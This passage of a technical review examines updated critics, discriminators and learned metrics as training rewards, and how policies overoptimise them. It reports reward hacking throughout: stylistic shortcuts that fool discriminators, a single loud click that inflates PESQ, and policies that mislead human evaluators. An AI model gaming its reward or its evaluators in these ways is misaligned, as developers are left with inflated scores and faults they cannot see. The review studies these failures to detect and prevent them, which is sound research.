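An updated discriminator can also be too weak or too strong for the student to learn from. Chi and colleagues tested this by removing each part of the warm-up for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. In the table, GPT-4o compares the student's answers with its own, and a score of 50 means it rates them equally.

| Training | Main test set | Three other test sets |
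|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the teacher's answers | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without warming up the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without warming up the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

When the student had no warm-up, the discriminator could easily tell its answers from the teacher's, which weakened the training signal. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the student hardly improved after its own warm-up and scored slightly below the student that had only supervised training. So updating a critic that starts out too weak can be worse than having no critic.

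A larger discriminator didn't help either. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.8 on the main test set with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, compared with 48.9 with a discriminator its own size. Gao and colleagues had found that larger frozen reward models were more robust, but a discriminator that trains against a policy also has to stay close enough to that policy in ability.

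For three of the students, people compared GAD's answers with those from the same student before distillation and after supervised training on the teacher's answers. In almost all comparisons, GAD won more than half of the time and lost less than 30% of the time. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much updating the discriminator contributed, because the raters didn't compare the updated and frozen versions, and supervised training lacks both the discriminator and the on-policy samples.

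### Adv-GRPO and human ratings of images

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to test an updated critic for images. The paper compared two methods of training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). The baseline, Flow-GRPO, used a fixed PickScore, a reward model fitted to people's choices between images. The paper's own method, Adv-GRPO, started from the same PickScore and updated it during training.

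The references were eight images per prompt from another generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever the policy's images scored higher on average than the references, the training program treated this as possible hacking and adjusted the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher and the policy's images lower. PickScore was originally trained on human judgements, but these updates added no new human judgements.

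Training with a fixed reward raised the PickScore of SD3's images from 21.70 to 22.82, and training with an updated reward raised it about as much, to 22.78. People preferred the image quality of Adv-GRPO, the method that updates the reward, 70% of the time, even though its PickScore was no higher.

Updating the critic did not fully correct PickScore's bias. Compared with SD3 before training, people preferred the aesthetics of Adv-GRPO's images 72.6% of the time, but Adv-GRPO's image quality was worse. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower quality to a remaining bias in PickScore. They also report that the policy's images scored higher than the reference images throughout training, which is a sign of possible hacking by their own rule.

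Twelve evaluators compared images for 100 prompts in each of ten comparisons, making 12,000 judgements. However, the paper's appendix describes three annotators per question and 300 judgements in total. If that meant 30 per comparison, a win rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with less than 3 points for 1,200 independent judgements. The larger number seems more likely, since 30 votes can't produce reported rates such as 72.4%.

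### A trained head on DINO features

Mao and colleagues also built a discriminator on features from DINOv2. They froze the feature extractor and trained only a small classifier, or head, to tell Qwen-Image's pictures from the policy's. The head scores the features of the whole picture (weighted 70%) and of randomly chosen patches (30%). They updated the head ten times for every update of the policy.

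The baseline was Flow-GRPO trained on plain DINO similarity, the cosine of the angle between the features of an output and those of a reference image. People preferred the images produced using the trained head in 75.2% of comparisons for aesthetics and 66.3% for quality.

A trained head can respond to differences that cosine similarity almost ignores. Suppose one feature represents a picture's subject and another its sharpness. If the reference is (1, 0.3) and the output is (1, 0.05), their cosine similarity is 0.97, although the output is much less sharp. If this difference appears in most pairs, the head can learn to put nearly all its weight on sharpness. Once the policy makes sharper pictures, the head can learn to use another difference.

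This suggests a compromise between a frozen and an updated critic, in which the features stay fixed and only a small head is trained. The head can still use only what DINO represents, so it can't correct a fault that doesn't change the features.

### Better references or a better critic?

Mao and colleagues' reference images came from a stronger generator than SD3. Flow-GRPO with a fixed PickScore never used these images, so it might have done worse than Adv-GRPO because it lacked good examples rather than because its critic was frozen.

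Another experiment by Mao and colleagues supports this explanation, because good references helped even though no critic was updated. They trained SD3 to put readable text in pictures, using the accuracy of a text-recognition program as the reward. This program can't learn from reference images, so they left it fixed and added a second reward, the CLIP similarity between each output and a Qwen-Image reference. This version and Flow-GRPO both reached an accuracy of 0.91, but people preferred the aesthetics of the version with references 85.3% of the time.

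But access to the references is not enough by itself, since the DINO-similarity baseline also used them and lost to the trained head. People preferred the policy trained with the DINO head to one trained directly on reference images with a supervised loss, by more than 70% for both aesthetics and quality. Neither comparison isolates the effect of updating the critic, because the first also replaces a fixed formula with a trained classifier, and the second also replaces supervised training with reinforcement learning.

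Mao and colleagues did not include a frozen discriminator trained on the same references as a control. They could have trained the DINO head on Qwen-Image's pictures and SD3's initial outputs, frozen it, and trained the policy on its score. Any advantage of the updated head over the frozen one would then come from updating. The same test would work for PickScore, and Chi and colleagues did something close to it for text.

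A second useful control would use reference images no better than SD3's own best images. If the updated critic still improved SD3's output, its advantage would not depend on copying a stronger generator.

### Fewer steps with AdvDMD

*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an updated discriminator to train image generators that need only two or four denoising steps instead of several dozen. The discriminator scores partly denoised images as well as finished ones, so each step gets its own reward. Wang, Li and colleagues combined this reward with distillation from the original generator, and trained on image–caption pairs that Mao and colleagues provided.

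On DPG-Bench, which tests how well pictures follow detailed prompts, a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with a discriminator as a reward scored 84.65. The original generator scored 84.55 with 40 steps, and an earlier four-step method, DMD2, scored 82.38. The top score seems to come from a version that also used two fixed rewards, HPS (a preference model like PickScore) and CLIPScore. With the discriminator as the only reward, the score was 84.06. The fixed rewards apparently still helped when a discriminator was there to limit their faults.

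Wang and colleagues also trained four-step generators on fixed rewards alone. Training on HPS raised the HPS score from 0.282 to 0.324, but lowered DEQA, an automatic measure of image quality, from 4.14 to 3.91. The pictures had blurred areas and distorted colours. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the starting figures come from the original generator with 40 steps. Without a score for the untrained generator at four steps, it is hard to separate the damage caused by the reward from that caused by taking fewer steps.

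AdvDMD's results come from automatic benchmarks, and its ablations don't include a frozen copy of the discriminator. The paper therefore shows that an updated discriminator can work as a reward for fast image generators, but adds little evidence that updating it prevents reward hacking.

### When the critic forgets old faults

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If the student switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer, the discriminator's next batches will contain many refusals and almost no invented facts. The discriminator may then stop penalizing invented facts, and the student can return to them. Cai and colleagues suspected this kind of cycle when RARO became unstable without its store of past answers.

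*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) adds a store of recent comparisons between teacher and student to GAD. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this store, and the other half comes from the current student. GRPO still trains the student only on fresh answers, so old answers affect the student only through the reward.

Older answers also make the reward react less to sudden changes in the student. In the two-answer example, the references give A 80% of the time and the policy gives it 20% of the time, so a perfect discriminator scores A higher than B by 2.77. If half of the discriminator's student answers come from a pool in which A and B are equally common, A makes up 35% of all student answers and B 65%. The gap becomes

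log((0.8/0.35) / (0.2/0.65)) = 2.01.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily lead to a smaller update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so if a group contains only these two answers, gaps of 2.77 and 2.01 give the same advantages. As Ma and colleagues point out, the pool affects the update only if it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing. It can change both when the group contains many kinds of answers.

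The pool also introduces a bias. Once the policy gives A 80% of the time, a discriminator trained on fresh answers would score A and B equally. If the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B, the mixture is 65% A and 35% B, so A still scores 0.77 higher and training pushes the policy past the references. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate as long as it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds, but the proof assumes that this condition holds in a real run.

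Storing only recent comparisons keeps this bias small. Ma and colleagues' pool held 4,096 comparisons, which they say covers 16 training steps, in a run with 748 steps of adversarial training. The pool could reduce the effect of an abrupt change, but it couldn't supply the discriminator with examples of a fault that had disappeared a hundred steps earlier.

The experiments used two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5-Chat's answers as references. Averaged over four sets of chat prompts, students trained with the method scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than those trained with ordinary GAD, depending on the student and the judge. They scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but the combinations shared prompts, so they were not independent tests. All three judges were AI models, and no people rated the answers.

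Ma and colleagues also tracked the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer. Accuracy fell below 50% six times with ordinary GAD and once with the pool. These counts come from a single run of each method, and even six dips are few among 748 updates. Average accuracy was about 90% with either method, so the student's distribution was still far from matching the teacher's.

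In the same experiments, GAD itself showed smaller gains than in Chi and colleagues' tests with two of the three judges. For the Qwen student, ordinary GAD beat supervised training by an average of 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the judge. Chi and colleagues had measured a gain for this student of 1.6 points on the main test set and 1.7 on the others.

### When the critic learns style

A discriminator only has to distinguish the references from the policy's outputs, and style may be the easiest way to do that. If every expert solution to a maths problem begins with a short plan and the policy's solutions don't, the discriminator can separate them without checking any arithmetic. The policy can then get a higher reward by adding plans to wrong solutions. Updating the discriminator will eventually remove the advantage of writing a plan, but the next difference it finds may also be stylistic.

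*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changes the labels so that style is much less useful for telling positive examples from negative ones. The positive examples are expert solutions and policy solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert's. The negative examples are policy solutions with a different answer and expert solutions that contain deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. Both sets therefore include the policy's style and the expert's style.

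The study tested the remedy with a 3-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table's last column gives the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| How the critic's examples are labelled | Policy's accuracy | Correct solution scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| By source only | 31% | 62% |
| By agreement with the expert's answer | 56% | 77% |
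| By agreement, with corrupted expert solutions added | 56–58% | 78–85% |

Checking the answers produced most of the policy's improvement. The corrupted solutions hardly changed the policy's accuracy but made the critic better at ranking solutions. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 with source-based labels to 0.47 with the answer check and 0.54 with all the corruptions. With all the corruptions, its correlation with formatting was 0.11, down from 0.28.

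Checking answers adds information about quality that a label based only on source lacks. It needs no new human judgement, because the expert's answer is already in the data, but it works only where a program can compare final answers, so it could not label a poem or a piece of advice. GAD has no such check, and Chi and colleagues say it captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". Their tests measured how much judges liked the answers and included no problems with known solutions, so some of the improvement could be in style.

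Even with better labels and the stabilizing measures mentioned earlier, updating the critic did not always prevent reward hacking. When the critic scored every token, the reward sometimes rose without any lasting gain in accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way solved 38.4% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 70.1% after supervised training. With one score at the end of each solution, the same policy reached 85.8%. The study attributes the failure to errors in the critic's token-level scores, which make the reward noisier.

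If the critic's accuracy falls towards 50%, the policy may have learned either to reason like the expert or to fool the critic. Distinguishing between the two requires a separate measure of quality, which in this study was accuracy on held-out problems.

### Updating with new judgements

Labels based on an answer's source become less accurate as the policy improves. Suppose the policy writes a better answer than the reference for 60% of prompts. Careful human judges would choose the policy's answer for those prompts, but a discriminator's labels would still favour the reference. Training on these labels could teach the discriminator to penalize the qualities that make the policy's answers better.

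When the references are much better than the policy's outputs, the two kinds of label mostly agree. This was probably true at the start of training for GAD's small students, which imitated GPT-5-Chat, and for SD3 with references from Qwen-Image. Strong references therefore make it harder to measure the effect of updating the critic, but they may be necessary for a discriminator's updates to improve quality.

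Iterated RLHF updates the reward model with new judgements instead. After each round of training, developers sample answers from the latest policy, have judges compare them, retrain the reward model and train a policy on it again. The judges can favour an answer that is better than any reference and penalize a fault that is absent from the earlier data.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this process in simulation, with a gold reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. Overoptimisation decreased with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but it did not disappear, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. A single round of retraining may therefore not be enough. This fits the result of Baldo and colleagues, whose one attempt to repair a reward model failed, although their new pairs came from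 penalties that a language model had written.

The study also compared ways of starting each round. Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice but left less flexibility for optimization. A policy that continues from the last round keeps what it has learned, which probably includes habits that the previous reward model wrongly encouraged. Restarting removes those habits but also removes the real improvements, which the policy then has to relearn from the new reward model.

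The levelling off may be partly due to the limits of the reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. If the proxy can't represent the gold model's scores, more labels can't remove the remaining error.

Human judges are also less dependable than a gold model, which applies the same standard in every round. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators made more mistakes once the policy had been trained to win their approval. If those evaluators labelled the next round of answers, the new reward model would learn some of their mistakes. Developers who update a reward model this way need judges who can still recognize the policy's latest faults, and may have to give them more time or better tools as the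 policy improves.

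## Whether agreement with human judges predicts a good training signal

Developers usually choose a proxy by measuring how often it ranks pairs of outputs the same way people did. This takes far less computing than training a policy against every candidate. But the pairs come from ordinary models or artificial distortions, while training pushes a policy toward outputs the proxy scores highly, which may be unlike those in the pairs. To test whether agreement with people predicts a good training signal, researchers have trained models on many proxies and compared the results.

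### Eleven image metrics as training losses

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, trained networks to remove noise from photographs, remove blur, enlarge them fourfold, or compress them. For each task, they trained one network for each of 11 metrics. They trained every network first on mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between pixels, and then on its own metric. Viewers saw two networks' versions of a photograph beside the original and chose the better version. The 20 photographs gave 4,400 pairs across the four tasks, and at least five of the 25 viewers judged each pair.

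Mean absolute error and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales, gave the best results for removing noise. LPIPS and DISTS were best for the other three tasks. Many metrics that had matched human ratings well in earlier tests worked less well as training losses than mean absolute error.

The table shows how little the earlier tests predicted about how well a metric would match viewers' choices between the trained networks' pictures. The second column gives each metric's rank correlation (1 is a perfect match) with human ratings of TID2013, a standard set of 3,000 artificially distorted pictures. The other columns give the percentage of viewers' choices that the metric matched. VSI and FSIM are formulas that compare features such as edges.

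| Metric | Correlation on TID2013 | Noise removal | Blur removal | Enlarging | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.89 | 51.8 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| FSIM | 0.85 | 52.2 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 60.2 | 79.0 | 70.4 | 83.3 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 65.7 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 83.4 |

Of the ten metrics tested on TID2013, VSI had the highest correlation with human ratings and LPIPS the second lowest. On the trained networks' pictures, VSI's agreement with viewers was close to chance. The drop is partly due to the test's design. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored better on that metric than the other networks did, so a metric whose network made ugly pictures was bound to disagree with viewers.

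VSI and FSIM depend heavily on how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The networks trained on them learned to add ripples along edges, which have much the same brightness changes as real detail. A related metric, GMSD, has a flaw that is evident from its formula. It measures how much the error varies across the picture, so a picture with the same large error everywhere gets a perfect score.

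Agreement with human judges would have better predicted which metrics gave a good training signal if it had been measured on the BAPPS pairs from real algorithms. On those pairs, LPIPS ranked first or second of 13 metrics for each of four kinds of algorithm, and DISTS was always in the top three. The margins were sometimes only a fraction of a point, though, and the rankings did not predict that mean absolute error would do so well at removing noise. Ding and colleagues also designed DISTS, but their viewers didn't know the purpose of the study.

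Before training any networks, Ding and colleagues used a test that needs no human ratings to decide which metrics to train on. They started from noise, or from a heavily compressed copy of a photograph, and adjusted the pixels to improve a metric's score against the original. With several of the 17 metrics they tried, the final picture scored much better than the compressed copy but looked worse. Like metamers, these pictures show which differences a metric misses. The researchers left out PieAPP, a learned metric that they say discards too much information. Of the 13 metrics compared on QADS, a set of 980 enlarged photographs, PieAPP had the highest correlation with human ratings.

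### Better classifiers and worse distances

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, tested whether features from a better classifier give a better feature-space distance. They trained 722 networks to classify small ImageNet pictures, computed an LPIPS-style distance from each network's features, weighting them all equally, and measured how well each distance agreed with human judgements on BAPPS.

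Agreement rose with classification accuracy at first and then fell. The best distances came from networks that classified only 20% to 40% of the pictures correctly. ResNet-6, which has six layers, agreed with people 69.1% of the time. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of pictures correctly and agreed with people 68.5% of the time, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and agreed 67.2% of the time. Some shallow networks whose training stopped after a few passes reached 70.2% agreement, as good as distances fitted directly to the human choices.

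Kumar and colleagues tested whether better classifiers learn to ignore distortions that people notice. They found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its agreement with people, so the cause remains unknown. The differences are also small, at two or three points. They didn't train anything on these distances, and given Ding's results, we can't assume that the network that scored 70.2% would make the best loss. The study does show that a network's accuracy at its original task is a poor way to choose a feature extractor.

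### A speech score that rises as speech gets worse

Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) compares a processed recording with the clean original and predicts the rating that listeners would give. It became an official standard for telecommunication systems in 2001. The standard has since been withdrawn in favour of POLQA, but researchers who build noise-removal systems still use PESQ widely.

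For *The PESQetarian* (2024), de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues used different losses to train the same network to remove background noise. One version minimized squared error and another maximized a differentiable copy of PESQ. In the table, DNSMOS is an automatic quality score that doesn't need a clean original, and the last column gives the error rate of a speech-recognition program.

| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | Word errors |
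|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The network trained on PESQ scored 3.82 on that metric, which would have counted as state of the art. But when ten audio experts rated ten recordings, they gave this network the lowest ratings, below the untreated noisy recordings, probably because it added high-pitched sounds. They preferred the network trained on squared error. The PESQ-trained network's POLQA and DNSMOS scores had also fallen, so a developer could have caught this failure by checking a second metric, without using listeners.

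De Oliveira and colleagues trained another version of the network to maximize PESQ while distorting the sound as much as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then replaced the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666, leaving the rest unchanged. This raised PESQ to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time.

The trick works because PESQ adjusts the loudness of the two recordings before comparing them, and it estimates loudness by adding up squared samples. Suppose a four-second recording has 64,000 samples whose squares add up to 640. The click adds about 444,000, roughly 700 times as much, so PESQ gets the loudness wrong and greatly underestimates the noise. The click doesn't lower the score either, because it is in the first sample, which a later step multiplies by zero. Estimating loudness in a way that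 ignores extreme samples stopped this trick and hardly changed the scores of ordinary recordings, but it didn't stop the high-pitched sounds.

The flaw a network finds depends on its random starting weights and the exact loss, so training on PESQ may not always go this badly. Still, *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies and found that neither PESQ nor word error rate consistently agrees with human judgement. For example, word errors can fall while synthetic speech becomes less natural.

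### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the usual way of comparing reward models for language, which is to count how often a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one on chat, reasoning and safety prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) later reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance after RLHF.

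*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The labels come mainly from programs that check answers, AI judges and manual review. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare AI judges, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

Malik and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in two uses. For best-of-n sampling, they had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as maths and coding. The best-of-16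 column averages a different set of tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

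The benchmark identified the very bad reward models. Among the nine in the first row, though, a 19-point difference in benchmark score barely affected the policy. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, showed the same pattern, and weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

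Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's model family, rather than simply download the high-scoring model. Their evidence is fairly limited, since only three of the reward models came from outside the policy's family. The tests also measured skills, so they don't show which policy people would have preferred.

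### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training also uses the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these gaps by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. If the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the variance and the gradient are both small.

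Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C one third of the time each, and two reward models score them as follows.

| | True value | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0003 | 0.127 |
| Average true value after one update | 0.5 before the update | 0.502 | 0.541 |

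With a learning rate of 1, the update changes each answer's log-probability, before rescaling, by the answer's probability times its score minus the average score. For A, the change is 0.007 with the accurate model and 0.167 with the less accurate one. The less accurate model wrongly ranks C above B, but one step with it improves the policy about 18 times as much.

In this example, a developer could multiply the accurate model's scores by about 20, but in real training one scale has to suit all prompts and answers. A reward model may score sensible answers far above nonsense but give two sensible answers almost the same score, and a policy that already writes sensibly then learns slowly. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which enlarges such small gaps along with any noise, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO.

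"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The variance also depends on the policy being trained, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and, as in the gold-judge experiments, used another reward model as the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on existing answer pairs, which is what benchmarks measure. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was perfectly accurate but had deliberately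 compressed scores, which makes accuracy look less useful than it usually is.

Accuracy mattered more later in training. Policies trained on less accurate reward models improved quickly, but their true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. If a reward model is inaccurate, large gaps between its scores make the policy learn the wrong behaviour faster.

Low variance might explain why the Llama-based reward models in Malik's experiments were good at choosing among Tulu's answers but bad at training Tulu. Malik and colleagues did not measure variance, so this is a guess. The policy may also have moved towards answers that those reward models judged inaccurately.

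### Tests that look for weak points

Random test pairs rarely show where a proxy fails. In 2008 Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced maximum differentiation competition, which, as Ding and colleagues explain, generates the images that best tell two metrics apart. A competition between metrics M and N goes like this:

1. Take a reference picture and a degraded copy, and record the score that M gives the copy.
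2. Change the copy to make N's score as good as possible while keeping M's score fixed.
3. Start again from the same copy and make N's score as bad as possible, again with M's score fixed.
4. Ask people which of the two resulting pictures is closer to the reference. If they clearly choose the one N prefers, M has missed a visible difference. If they see no difference, N is reacting to something people don't notice.
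5. Swap the two metrics and repeat.

The striped picture from earlier can serve as the reference, with pixel error as M and the average difference between horizontal neighbours as the feature behind N. Among pictures with a pixel error of 0.25, the plain grey card has the largest N distance, and one with the smallest is the stripes with a quarter of the rows shifted by one pixel. People would say the shifted version is closer to the reference, so pixel error loses. When the roles are swapped, N's distance is held at 0 and pixel error ranges from 0 for the original stripes to 1 for the fully shifted ones. People can hardly tell these two apart, so pixel error loses again.

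N wins both rounds, but it also gives a distance of 0 to a checkerboard, which looks nothing like stripes. No one sees the checkerboard during the competition, because its pixel error of 0.5 is not at either extreme. A win therefore shows that a metric is better than its rival where the two disagree most, but it doesn't reveal flaws that both metrics share. Ding and colleagues add that the generated pictures can be too unnatural to matter much in practice. A later version restricts the search to a fixed collection of realistic pictures.

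Developers can write test pairs directly for faults they already know about. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one that GPT-4o-mini has rewritten to appeal to a known bias. The rewritten answer is still wrong, but it is longer, more positive in tone, or in a structured format such as a numbered list. A reward model passes if it scores the correct answer higher. The benchmark has three sets for text and three for descriptions of images, each with 920 test pairs and 80 examples for adapting the reward model. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests sensitivity to small changes in content and resistance to bias from style, according to *Sailing by the Stars*.

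A reward model can fail a PreferenceHack pair because it favours length or because it doesn't know the right answer. Scoring the incorrect answer before and after the rewrite would show which. A model that passes may still have other biases. Nobody would have written a test for the word "galactic" before Baldo's story-writing policy began to use it in nearly every story.

### What each test can reveal, and its cost

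The figures in the last column are either from the studies above or simple estimates.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out pairs | Wrong rankings of ordinary outputs | Flaws that only training reaches; small gaps between scores | None with existing labels; about 2,000 new ones for a margin of error of 2 points |
| Reward variance on the policy's outputs | Slow learning | Whether the scores are right | None |
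| Optimizing one picture or recording directly | Information the proxy ignores | Whether a policy would find the same flaw | None, apart from a quick look or listen |
| Pairs with known biases | Length, format and similar biases | Any bias not on the list | None if the correct answer is known |
| Maximum differentiation | The largest disagreements between two metrics | Flaws that both share | 200 for 20 pictures, two pairs each and five viewers |
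| Training on the proxy, then asking people | Flaws that training exploited in that run | Flaws that appear later or with another policy | 500 ratings for the PESQ study; at least 22,000 choices for Ding's |

Only the last test measures what developers want to know, and it depends on the judges being able to see the faults, which the misled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could not. It also takes less work than Ding's total suggests, because most developers have one task and a few candidates. They can discard the worst proxies using the tests that need no new judgements, train briefly on the two or three that remain, and have people compare the results. A hundred comparisons give a margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to detect a failure as bad as the PESQ-trained network's. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split takes about 2,400 comparisons.
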